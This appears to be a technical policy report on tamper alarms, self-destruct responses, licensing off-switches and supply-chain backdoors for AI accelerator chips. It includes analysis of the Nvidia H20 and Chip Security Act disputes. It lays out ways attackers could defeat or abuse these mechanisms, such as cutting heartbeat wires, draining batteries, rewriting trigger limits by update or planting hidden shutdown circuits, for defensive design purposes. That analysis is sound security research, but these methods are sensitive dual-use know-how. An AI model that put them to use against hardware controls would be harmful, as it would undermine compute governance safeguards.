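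Capacitors in an unplugged accelerator gradually lose their charge. If a capacitor lost half its voltage every day, after three days it would have one-eighth of its voltage and one sixty-fourth of its energy, so the 12.5 joules in the earlier example would fall to about 0.2. A battery could keep the capacitors charged during transport or storage. Petrie and Aarne allow for a battery inside or outside the enclosure. An outside battery is easier to replace, but an attacker can disconnect it, so the tamper response would still need an energy reserve inside.

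The attacker might also leave the power alone and cut the wire between the sensor and the response circuit. An alarm that signals only when something is wrong would then stay silent. OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification* describes response signals that carry a heartbeat, a regular pulse that shows the connection is working, and losing it triggers the response. Each signal also travels as a pair of opposite values, so forcing one wire to a fixed value produces a mismatch. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the alarm system also describes regular test messages that confirm the alarm senders are still active.

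Petrie and Aarne would let several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker could not disable it by attacking one point. Designers would also have to remove any setting that turns the response off. PolarFire chips, for example, can't erase themselves this way while a particular suspend mode is enabled.

A heartbeat is riskier when the response destroys the chip, because a loose connection would look like an attack. One compromise is to lock the chip and erase its keys when the heartbeat stops, and to destroy the processor only if another sensor also detects tampering. An attacker could then keep the processor from being destroyed by cutting the heartbeat wire without triggering any other sensor, but this should be difficult if the sensors are spread around the enclosure.

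## False alarms, repairs and loss of power

Many accidental faults, such as a loose connection, could set off an accelerator's tamper alarm. Because the response is automatic, the accelerator may erase its keys or permanently disable its processor before anyone finds out what happened.

### Innocent causes

| Event | Why it resembles tampering | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration in transport | It can crack a conductor or loosen a connector | Flexible mounts, and a lock instead of erasure when a contact flickers |
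| Coolant leak | Liquid between two conductors raises their capacitance and may connect them | A separate leak detector |
| Temperature swing | The resistance of a metal mesh changes | Correcting each reading for temperature |
| Ageing sensor | Its readings drift out of the permitted range | Regular recalibration |
| Failed update | The firmware no longer matches its expected measurements | A good copy that the device can restore |
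| Dead battery | The sensors lose power, as they would if an attacker cut the supply | An early warning and a second battery |

Small changes in resistance can cause a false alarm. If the 10,000-ohm mesh in the earlier example is copper, warming it by about 5°C takes it past its upper limit of 10,200 ohms. If ageing adds 50 ohms a year, the mesh reaches the limit in four years. The circuit could adjust the permitted range to follow slow drift, but then an attacker could avoid detection by changing the resistance just as slowly.

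*Tamper Resistance* describes the same trade-off between false and missed alarms in HSMs. It mentions that Ross Anderson's group bought cryptographic modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived, but this anecdote doesn't establish a false-alarm rate. Makers of HSMs and payment terminals may know how often their devices erase themselves by mistake. No field rate exists for self-disabling accelerators because none has reached the stage of a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne make rare false alarms a design goal but set no numerical target. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low false-alarm rate per chip could cause problems in a cluster of thousands.

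### What false alarms would cost

Some invented figures show how much the rate matters. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips, and each gives one false alarm per 1,000 device-years, where a device-year is one device in service for one year. If the response is permanent, the owner loses 100 chips a year. Suppose also that real intrusions occur once per 100,000 device-years and that the sensors detect 99 percent of them. The share of alarms that are real is then

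0.99 / (100 + 0.99) = 0.98%

About 99 alarms in 100 are false, even though the sensors detect nearly every intrusion, so an inspector could not treat an alarm as proof of cheating. A dishonest owner could also hide tampering among the false alarms. Ruining ten chips a year while practising an attack would raise the annual number of alarms from 100 to about 110, which is within normal year-to-year variation.

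The direct loss from 100 false alarms a year would be $3 million at $30,000 per chip, only 0.1 percent of what the fleet cost. The false alarms would also add little to the interruptions that training runs already have. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates from experience at Meta that a training run on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. That is about 29,000 failures a year, so 100 false alarms would add only 0.3 percent.

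The warning from O'Gara and colleagues therefore applies mainly to much higher false-alarm rates, or to alarms that go off together. A power surge or a faulty update could affect every chip in a data centre at once. If such an event had a 1 percent chance each year of disabling the whole fleet, the expected loss would be 1,000 chips a year, ten times the loss from isolated false alarms.

### Combining sensors

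Suppose a chip has three sensors, each of which misses 5 percent of intrusions and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days. If any one sensor can trigger the response, an intruder has to escape all three:

- missed intrusions: 0.05³ = 0.0125%
- false alarms: 1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3% of days

If two sensors have to agree, the chip misses an intrusion whenever at least two of them miss it:

- missed intrusions: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%
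- false alarms: 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.0003% of days

| What triggers the response | Missed intrusions | Days with a false alarm | False alarms a year among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sensor, with no others fitted | 5% | 0.1% | 36,500 |
| Any one of three | 0.0125% | 0.3% | 109,000 |
| Any two of three | 0.725% | 0.0003% | 109 |

Requiring two sensors to agree stops more intruders and causes fewer false alarms than relying on a single sensor. Letting each sensor trigger on its own, as Petrie and Aarne favour, would stop even more intruders, but with these sensors it would cause about one false alarm per chip per year.

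A graduated response can use both rules by locking the chip when one sensor gives an alarm and destroying its processor only when a second does too. With the figures above, the fleet would still have about 300 mistaken locks a day, nearly four times the rate of ordinary failures that Salpekar and colleagues expect in a training run of that size. The sensors would have to improve. If each gave a false alarm on 0.01 percent of days, there would be about 30 mistaken locks a day and one mistaken destruction a year.

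All of this assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, which is doubtful because a voltage spike could disturb all three sensors at once. If that happened on one day in 100,000, the false-alarm rate under the two-sensor rule would more than quadruple, from 0.0003 to 0.0013 percent.

Sensors are even less likely to miss intrusions independently of one another, because attackers choose their methods. If 2 percent of intruders know how to blind all three sensors, no voting rule can bring the miss rate below 2 percent. Sensors that measure different things, such as resistance, light and radio waves, should share fewer weaknesses than three copies of the same mesh. They also need separate power supplies and wiring, and the circuit that counts their votes must be hard to attack too.

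### Why repairs limit the size of an enclosure

False alarms would probably be much rarer than ordinary breakdowns. If each accelerator has a 5 percent chance of needing service in a year, the chance that at least one of n accelerators needs it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 34 percent for an enclosure with eight accelerators and 97.5 percent for one with 72.

The 5 percent is an assumption that recent failure data can only roughly test. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in training on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, and attribute 78 percent of them to hardware. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 10.5 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year. But many interruptions don't require a repair. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering interrupted training runs, cites two reports in which restarting the job on the same hardware was enough for 22.7 percent of failures in 19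 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. If those shares held at Meta, between 2.8 and 8.1 failures per 100 GPUs a year would need more than a restart.

Not all failures in GPU clusters require someone to touch the hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Ten had error codes for which the standard remedy is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. It does not specify whether the rate is per GPU or per server. If it is per server, with eight GPUs in each, that is 3 to 7.5 percent per GPU a year. None of these figures is a direct count of hands-on repairs to accelerators, but 5 percent per GPU a year seems a reasonable working assumption.

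| Yearly chance that one accelerator needs service | 4 in an enclosure | 8 in an enclosure | 72 in an enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | 22% | 89% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 28% | 49% | 99.8% |

The choice of rate therefore hardly matters for a full rack. The yearly rate would have to fall to about 0.57 percent for 72 accelerators to have the same 34 percent chance as eight.

The formula also assumes that faults are spread evenly, but a few bad machines often cause many of the faults. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half the times operators kept a server out of a job. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven servers. Fewer enclosures would then need opening than the table suggests, but those few would need opening repeatedly. Running the accelerators hard for a few weeks before sealing them in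 might expose some of the bad ones.

Other parts inside the enclosure fail too. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), an account of a large data-centre operator's own network card, reports that pulling the card out and plugging it back in resolved the fault in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 39 percent for another vendor's card in the same machines. Doing this takes seconds on an open server but would break the seal on an enclosed one. Designers could leave the network card outside the enclosure, but the guarantee processor has to be inside, and Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to put it.

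### Spare accelerators

An enclosure with more spare accelerators can stay shut longer. Suppose a rack has 72 accelerators and the owner needs 64, leaving eight spares. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, about 3.6 fail in the first year on average, and the chance that more than eight fail is about 1 percent.

The spares become more likely to run out as the rack ages. Over the working life of about three years that O'Gara and colleagues assume for accelerators, the chance of more than eight failures rises to 72 percent. Keeping the chance of running out near 1 percent would take 17 spares, almost a quarter of the rack. The owner could use the spares until they are needed, so their capacity would not all be wasted, but the rack would gradually lose computing power. Spare accelerators can't replace a shared part such as a pump or power supply, which would need its own backup.

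For a rack, a mix of spares and one planned opening a year seems more practical than three years without opening it.

### Batteries and power cuts

An alarm that treated every loss of mains power as an attack could disable a whole data centre in one power cut. Power faults are a normal part of running a cluster, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the server failures in one training deployment to them. The sensors therefore have to switch to a battery when the power fails.

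The battery's life in hours is its capacity in milliamp-hours divided by the current the circuit draws in milliamps. Suppose a battery holds 1,000 milliamp-hours. A mesh circuit that draws 0.01 milliamps could run for 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, if the battery lost no charge on its own. A radio sensor that draws 50 milliamps for 2.5 seconds every minute would average about 2.1 milliamps and drain the same battery in 20 days. These currents are invented, but if real ones are similar, an accelerator should probably rely on a mesh while it is unplugged and use radio sensing only when it has mains power.

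Designers also have to decide what happens when the battery runs low. If the alarm stops working, an attacker can unplug the accelerator and wait for the battery to drain. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that triggers the response shortly before the battery is empty. That stops the attacker but also disables an accelerator forgotten in a warehouse. Erasing the keys seems the better response in this case, because an authority could later issue new ones, whereas nobody could restore a destroyed processor.

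Technicians must be able to replace batteries without causing an alarm. O'Gara and colleagues propose a large battery outside the barrier and a smaller one inside. Removing the outer battery starts a countdown long enough for maintenance, and the inner battery triggers the response if nobody fits a replacement in time. An inner battery of 20 milliamp-hours could run the mesh circuit above for 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. A much shorter countdown, perhaps a week, would leave plenty of energy for the response.

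### Opening an enclosure with permission

Most repairs are predictable enough for a technician to ask permission first. An authorised service mode could work like this:

1. The device issues a signed request with its serial number, the fault and a random number.
2. The authority checks the request and signs a permit that contains the same random number and an expiry time.
3. The device checks the permit, erases its working keys and user data, and holds the accelerator in reset.
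4. The device then ignores the sensors that the repair will disturb, while the others stay active.
5. After the repair, the device tests every sensor and takes new reference readings. It stays locked until it receives new keys.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old permit. Erasing the keys before the opening stops a dishonest technician from stealing them. The processor survives because the permit suspends only the destructive response.

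A service mode weakens the barrier by providing an approved way through it. Someone who steals the key for signing permits could open any number of enclosures without disabling any chips. A technician with a genuine permit could add a hidden connection that bypasses the guarantee processor. The new reference readings would include that connection, so the alarm would accept it as normal.

Supervision may not stop people from disguising tampering as maintenance. *Tamper Resistance* expresses doubt that a minimum-wage guard can make sure a specialist uses only the permitted tools on an unfamiliar machine. Petrie and Aarne therefore want any development project to include access procedures that prevent such disguised tampering, and they list the maintenance needs of accelerators among the uncertainties to investigate.

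The number of repairs makes the problem worse. With eight accelerators per enclosure, the fleet of 100,000 would have 12,500 enclosures, and about 4,200 of them would need opening at least once a year. This example assumes one real intrusion a year, so an inspector would have to find it among thousands of legitimate openings. Photographing the inside before and after each repair would help, as would sending two technicians from different organisations. Limiting the service mode to a compartment with pumps, fans and batteries would help more, because a permit would then give no access to the accelerator or guarantee processor.

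### Giving a chip new keys

After a repair or a false alarm, an intact accelerator needs re-enrolment, meaning new keys that other devices and inspectors will accept. The device can no longer prove that it hasn't been tampered with, so somebody has to examine the hardware.

IBM's engineers could not reliably tell an intact card from a reconstructed one, so the safest procedure for an accelerator is to replace as much of its security hardware as possible. An inspector removes the old enclosure and guarantee processor, checks the circuit board for added parts, and fits a new enclosure and processor from a trusted supply. The device installs signed firmware and generates a new pair of keys internally, as IBM's card does in the factory. The authority then certifies the new public key and cancels the old certificate. This works only if the guarantee processor is separate from the accelerator chip,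 since otherwise replacing the processor means replacing the whole chip.

If re-enrolment reset a chip's operation counter to zero, an owner close to a limit could set off the alarm on purpose to get a fresh allowance. The authority should instead restore the last signed total and add the most operations the chip could have performed since then. For a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and last reported a week ago, that would add about 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

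The owner can hold the re-enrolment keys if the alarm protects the owner's secrets, but can't hold them alone if the alarm enforces a rule against the owner. The manufacturer could hold them in the second case, but every other party would then have to trust the manufacturer.

Petrie and Aarne propose requiring signatures from k of n parties for firmware updates, and the same rule could govern re-enrolment. If three of five parties had to sign, two dishonest parties could not revive a compromised chip, and re-enrolment would still be possible with two parties unavailable. However, three parties could block a re-enrolment by refusing to sign. In general, k parties can approve a chip and n − k + 1 can block it, so raising k makes wrongful approval harder but blocking easier.

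The speed of re-enrolment also matters. If 4,200 eight-accelerator enclosures a year each waited 30 days for re-enrolment, about 2,800 accelerators, or 2.8 percent of the fleet, would be idle at any time, far more than the 100 chips lost to false alarms. Cutting the wait to five days would reduce the idle share to about 0.5 percent, but the holders would then have to handle about 12 requests a day without approving them automatically.

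## How an outsider could still cause a shutdown

Anyone whose signature a locked accelerator needs can keep it out of service by refusing to sign, without sending a command or touching the hardware. A chip with a local trigger can therefore still be under outside control. The separate, self-contained alarm circuits in the flexHEG design solve only part of the problem.

### What a self-contained trigger needs

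The simplest trigger is a comparator, a circuit whose output changes when one voltage exceeds another. One voltage comes from the mesh in the enclosure wall, and fixed resistors set the other, which is the limit. When someone cuts the mesh, its voltage crosses the limit, and the comparator's output starts the erasure or destroys the processor. The circuit runs no program and cannot receive messages.

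To keep it that way, designers must not let any wire carry data into the trigger from the network, the guarantee processor or the update system. The guarantee processor still needs a signal when an alarm occurs, so that it can report the alarm. A one-way link could carry that signal, for example a small light inside the trigger that shines on a detector outside it.

The manufacturer also has to fix the limits permanently, because anyone who can change a limit can set off the alarm. This rules out recalibrating an ageing sensor, but that may be acceptable if the sensor drifts slowly. The 10,000-ohm mesh in the earlier example drifts by 50 ohms a year, so it would drift by 150 ohms over a three-year working life, and its permitted range allows for 200. Temperature changes would use up that margin much faster, so the trigger needs its own temperature sensor and a built-in correction. Radio sensing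 is poorly suited to this design, because comparing hundreds of frequencies with a stored reference requires a processor and a program. The manufacturer would have to put that program in read-only memory, where nobody could correct it.

The trigger's battery belongs inside the enclosure, so that whoever controls the building's power can neither silence the alarm nor set it off.

A service mode for repairs requires an exception to the ban on inputs, because the device must accept a signed permit that suspends its tamper response. Designers can build the device so that a permit suspends the destructive response but never triggers it. However, the permit also makes the device erase its working keys before a repair, which an outsider could use to cause a shutdown. The device should therefore accept a permit only in reply to a request that someone started at the machine itself.

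These measures isolate the alarm, but the guarantee processor can also stop the accelerator by blocking its data, and it accepts updates from outside.

### Five routes for outside control

| Route | Who could use it | What access they need | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update that changes the trigger | Whoever can sign firmware | The signing keys, and a way to get the update installed | Limits and response circuits that no update can change |
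| A compulsory update that never comes | Anyone whose signature the update needs | None, since they only have to refuse | No forced updates |
| Refusal to re-enrol or repair | Holders of the re-enrolment keys, or the only supplier of parts | None, once a chip has locked or broken | Several independent certifiers, and a stock of parts |
| Conditions that resemble tampering | An intruder, or someone who controls the building's power or cooling | Access to the device or its surroundings | A destructive response only to a breached enclosure |
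| A hidden command circuit | The designer or manufacturer, or someone who has infiltrated them | Access before delivery, and usually a way to reach the chip later | Inspection before sealing, which reduces the risk but can't remove it |

If the designers had stored the mesh's resistance limits in updatable firmware, an update could narrow the permitted range from 9,800–10,200 ohms to 9,999–10,001 ohms. Ordinary temperature changes would then set off the alarm in every device that installed the update. Secure boot would accept the update because its signature would be genuine. Fixing the limits in hardware prevents this, but it also prevents a manufacturer from correcting limits it has set too tightly.

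Designers can't freeze the guarantee processor in the same way, because it has to run rules that people can change. Petrie and Aarne propose a k-of-n rule for updates, in which each approving party signs a hash of the firmware and the device checks for valid signatures from k different parties. Replacing the whole system could require more signatures than changing a setting within an agreed range. But an update can also change k or the list of parties, so a coalition large enough to approve one such update could give itself permanent control.

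Dalrymple originally envisioned flexHEG with permanent limits on what later updates could contain. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Somebody would have to define a "kill switch" precisely in a formal language and enforce the definition with a layer of firmware that nobody could correct.

### When nobody signs the next update

Aarne and Petrie explain that compulsory updates are meant to stop owners from keeping old rules or firmware with known bugs. Whoever signs the updates could lock a data centre's chips by refusing to sign the next one. Cutting the data centre's network connection would not be enough, because updates can arrive by any channel, including a memory stick.

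In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and all of them must sign every update. A single approver could therefore lock every accelerator by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie are particularly worried about a state that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, because it could keep computing while everyone else's chips locked.

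Their remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the life of the current version. The number of signatures an extension needs determines who can abuse it. With three approvers, the options are:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers who must refuse to lock the chips | Approvers who could secretly extend old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. The chips could attest which version of the rules they run, but the state might claim that some chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, which might prevent two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

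A chip with expired firmware could fall back on a basic set of rules instead of locking completely. It might still work in small clusters, or run models that the authorities had already approved. But nobody could reliably make owners install a correction to these rules, so a loophole might last as long as the chips.

If updates are never forced, an outsider can't use one to shut down the chip. This works well for a device that only proves claims about its use, because each signed claim can include the firmware version and the recipient can decide whether to accept it. If the device enforces rules, its designers have to choose between letting owners avoid new rules by refusing updates and letting outsiders stop the chip.

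Location checks can create the same dependence. If a chip runs only after measuring its distance from a trusted server, the server's operator can stop it by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the requests anonymous, so that the operator can't single out one chip, and having several states run servers. An operator could still ignore all anonymous requests, so having several independent servers seems more important.

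### Refused repairs and induced alarms

Refusing repairs works more slowly. Suppose each enclosure holds eight accelerators, each with a 5 percent chance per year of needing service, and nobody authorises repairs. If one fault stops the whole enclosure, 66 percent of enclosures still work after one year and 29 percent after three. If the other accelerators can keep running, 86 percent of all accelerators still work after three years. An enclosure that tolerates faults therefore greatly weakens this kind of pressure.

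An owner can stockpile guarantee processors and enclosures, but not the signatures that make other devices trust them. Several independent bodies, perhaps including one in the owner's country, could each be allowed to certify repaired chips, but any of them could then also certify a chip that had been tampered with.

An outsider could set off the trigger without a signature or a data connection, because even an isolated trigger responds to its surroundings and can't detect why a reading has changed. This adds little danger for a single accelerator, since an intruder standing next to it could smash it instead. Disturbing a building's power or cooling is more serious because it could affect thousands of devices at once, and an attacker could do it from another country if the building's controls are connected to a network.

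Designers can limit the harm by matching the response to the evidence of tampering. Heat or an unstable power supply should only pause the chip, like the soft events in the IBM 4770, and only a breach of the enclosure should destroy the processor. Interfering with the cooling would then cause only a temporary outage, as it could in any data centre. Extreme cold should still make the device erase its keys, because of data remanence, but leave the processor intact. The owner would then depend on whoever controls re-enrolment, so deliberately triggering an alarm can give that party power it would not otherwise have.

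### Hidden command circuits

A hidden command circuit compares incoming data with a secret pattern and stops the chip when they match. Somebody has to add the circuit during design or manufacture and later get the pattern to the chip, perhaps inside ordinary network traffic. A hidden timer could stop the chip without receiving a message.

Any imported processor could contain such a circuit, with or without a tamper alarm. But if the chip has a self-destruct mechanism, the circuit could trigger it, and the sealed enclosure makes the circuit harder for the owner to find. Keeping the alarm separate from the guarantee processor helps, because a hidden circuit in that processor would have no wire to the self-destruct mechanism, though it could still block the accelerator's data.

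Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device could lock whenever their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor then couldn't produce a false claim on its own. However, either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using processors from several manufacturers may increase the risk of sabotage, and describe a version with three processors that decide by majority.

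The difference is large. Suppose each processor has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a circuit that can make it give wrong outputs on command. The chance that hidden circuits could stop the device is then

- one processor: 1%
- two that must agree: 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%
- a majority of three: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The last figure assumes that the suppliers don't collude and that the circuit comparing the outputs is itself trustworthy.

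### The embedded off-switch

James Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* contrasts most clearly with a self-contained trigger. Each of its licence-checking security blocks controls a small but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and stops that operation unless it has recent authorisation. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, and ten thousand blocks would occupy about half a percent of an Nvidia H100.

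To get authorisation, a block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip sends to the authoriser, probably through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero. If a block performs a billion operations a second, a licence for 86.4 trillion operations lasts a day.

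The licensing system should be hard to bypass, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks that enforce it without damaging the circuits they control. There is no "off" command, but if the authoriser stops replying, the chip stops once its allowance of use runs out. The allowance also resets to zero when the chip loses power, so even a chip with days of use left needs new licences after a power cut.

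| Event | Chip with only a self-contained trigger | Chip with embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|
| The authoriser stops replying | Keeps running | Stops when its allowance runs out |
| The power fails and returns | Restarts | Restarts only with new licences |
| Somebody destroys every copy of the signing key | Keeps running | Stops permanently once its allowance runs out |
| Somebody cuts into the housing | Disables itself | Keeps running while licensed, unless the cut damages it |

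The chips depend heavily on the authoriser, even if it means well. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. The authoriser would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, and a long outage would stop all the chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. To avoid losing the signing key, the authoriser would keep encrypted copies in several places.

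Petrie suggests that the blocks could also contain circuits that reset the allowance when they detect attempts to disturb the supply voltage. A block would detect the attack locally, but it would need a new licence from outside to start again. A false alarm would therefore be harmless only if the authoriser issued one.

Requiring several authorisers to sign each licence protects against a stolen key, but lets any one of them stop the chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. This is much safer for the owner but weaker as a control, since one lenient state could license everyone. Ansari reports that no prototype exists for multi-party control of training runs, and lists how to deal with an unresponsive signatory as an open question.

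### Checking a device that must stay sealed

To confirm that an accelerator has no circuit for receiving shutdown commands, a buyer needs to look inside, but opening the enclosure triggers the tamper response. A service permit could let an inspector open the enclosure without destroying anything. It would not help much with inspecting the chip itself, because a thorough examination requires taking the chip apart and imaging its layers.

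Testing the chip from outside can't rule out a hidden shutdown circuit either. If the circuit responds to one 128-bit pattern, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible patterns, and trying them all at a billion a second would take around 10²² years.

An open design lets reviewers check whether the trigger has a data input or the guarantee processor has a shutdown command. Petrie and Aarne would keep the guarantee processor much smaller and simpler than the accelerator, so there is less to review. They also suggest building some or all of its logic on an FPGA. An FPGA's uniform structure may make physical inconsistencies easier to find. Its owner can also arrange the same logic in different ways, so someone planting a hidden circuit could not easily predict what it would connect to.

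Reviewers can miss a subtle weakness even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They expect weaknesses in physical defences to be even harder to find, because the science is less established than cryptography. They propose that rival states develop the enclosure together and justify every design choice to one another.

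An open design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Joint supervision of manufacturing addresses this, and it avoids the conflict between sealing and inspection because inspectors can examine the parts before the enclosure is sealed. In Aarne and Petrie's plan, each major bloc would have a representative in the factory. The manufacturing equipment might be locked to the approved design, and an organisation other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Chips would go to randomly chosen testing laboratories and customers, so a supplier could not send an altered batch to a particular country.

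Aarne and Petrie think even imperfect supervision would probably make attacks on production harder than other attacks. This seems reasonable for guarantee processors, but less so for the accelerators, whose designs are generally proprietary. Supervision also comes too late for accelerators already in use.

They also suggest that each bloc design and produce the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure the other could not defeat. They reject the same arrangement for guarantee processors because one bloc could use a deliberate flaw to restrict the other's chips. That objection seems to apply equally to an enclosure that can destroy the chip inside it. Aarne and Petrie expect that keeping the designing bloc away from the chips would prevent most abuse of backdoors, but it would not stop a hidden timer.

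If multi-party approval requires the buyer's government to sign every update, the supplier can't openly add a shutdown command after delivery. The government may still approve a command it hasn't noticed unless it studies the source code, compiles it and checks that the result has the same hash as the update. Signing updates also doesn't protect against a shutdown circuit that was in the hardware from the start.

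### Destroying random samples

Inspectors can learn about a large number of sealed devices by choosing some at random and taking them apart. If a fraction p of the chips have been altered and the inspectors take n samples from a large fleet, the chance of including at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

| Share of chips altered | Samples needed for a 95% chance of including one | Cost at $30,000 per chip |
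|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

Sampling is well suited to the threat of a mass shutdown. To be able to disable half of a country's accelerators, a supplier has to alter about half of them, and five random samples would then include an altered one 97 percent of the time. A supplier that altered only one chip in a thousand would be much harder to catch, but could directly disable very few of the accelerators.

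Aarne and Petrie propose testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand. Inspectors would check that the self-disablement mechanism responds to tampering, feed the device unusual inputs, and compare detailed images of the chip with the design. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. If the inspectors imaged only one in ten of the sampled chips to save money, the chance of imaging an altered chip would fall to 9.5 percent.

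Even when the sample includes an altered chip, the inspectors may not recognise it. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. One of Petrie's security blocks would make up about one two-millionth of that, and a hidden switch could be smaller still. If an examination recognises an altered chip with probability r, the chance of at least one discovery becomes 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ. For 300 samples with 1 percent of chips altered, the results are:

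| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance of at least one discovery |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% |

Aarne and Petrie don't give a recognition rate. These results may also be too optimistic because they treat every examination as an independent chance to find the alteration. If every altered chip contains the same circuit and the inspection method can't distinguish it from normal logic, inspectors could examine 300 altered chips and miss it every time. Using several laboratories with different methods would probably help more than examining more chips.

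Comparing chips with the design can't reveal a command circuit that is part of the design, because every chip would match. Only a review of the design itself could find the circuit, which is difficult if the manufacturer keeps the design secret.

This is a good reason to put the tamper trigger on a separate, very simple chip. If that chip were made with an older process that produces larger features, inspectors could realistically compare every transistor with a published drawing. They would have no equally thorough way to check the accelerator next to it.

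## Whether a local trigger removes the coercion concern

Even if inspectors could check every transistor in a tamper trigger, a buyer might still fear that the country supplying the chips could use them as leverage. That fear has already affected the trade in AI chips, although the public dispute is about shutdown commands and location tracking, not tamper triggers.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

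On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip it sold to Chinese customers. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks and submit evidence. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator's grounds were that some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions and that American AI experts had supposedly disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature.

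The fuller translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) does not identify the experts or describe a shutdown mechanism in the H20. A company can have a mature technology without building it into a particular chip. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the H20 contained a switch, though it is good evidence of what Beijing feared.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to a formal security review. In 2023, the American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 12 August 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, particularly for government or national security work.

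Nvidia denied the accusation on the day of the summons and published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August. The reply rejects both secret access and mandatory controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's consent. Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip designed to give the US government access to encrypted messages, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia does not object to remote wipe on phones, because it is optional software that the user controls.

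A local trigger avoids the first of these objections because there is no command for a hacker to steal. But Nvidia also describes a hardwired kill switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and a trigger that enforces a rule against its owner would also be permanent and beyond the owner's control. A trigger that owners requested to protect their own secrets would be more like the phone feature. Nvidia does not discuss tamper triggers in the post, so its view of either kind can only be inferred.

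### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would deal with smuggling by locating chips. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, attributes this to people familiar with the negotiations. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

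The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae, a news site relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, lists three ways to comply: site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and chips that signal their position. None of them would let the authorities disable a chip they found in the wrong country.

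Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the signalling could work. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Failing this check only gives investigators a reason to look for the chip, which keeps working.

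Beijing's statement treated tracking and shutdown as parts of one threat. This is technically wrong but politically understandable, because an authority that wants to shut down smuggled chips first has to identify them, and Congress may go further later. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved also directs the Commerce Department to study additional safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

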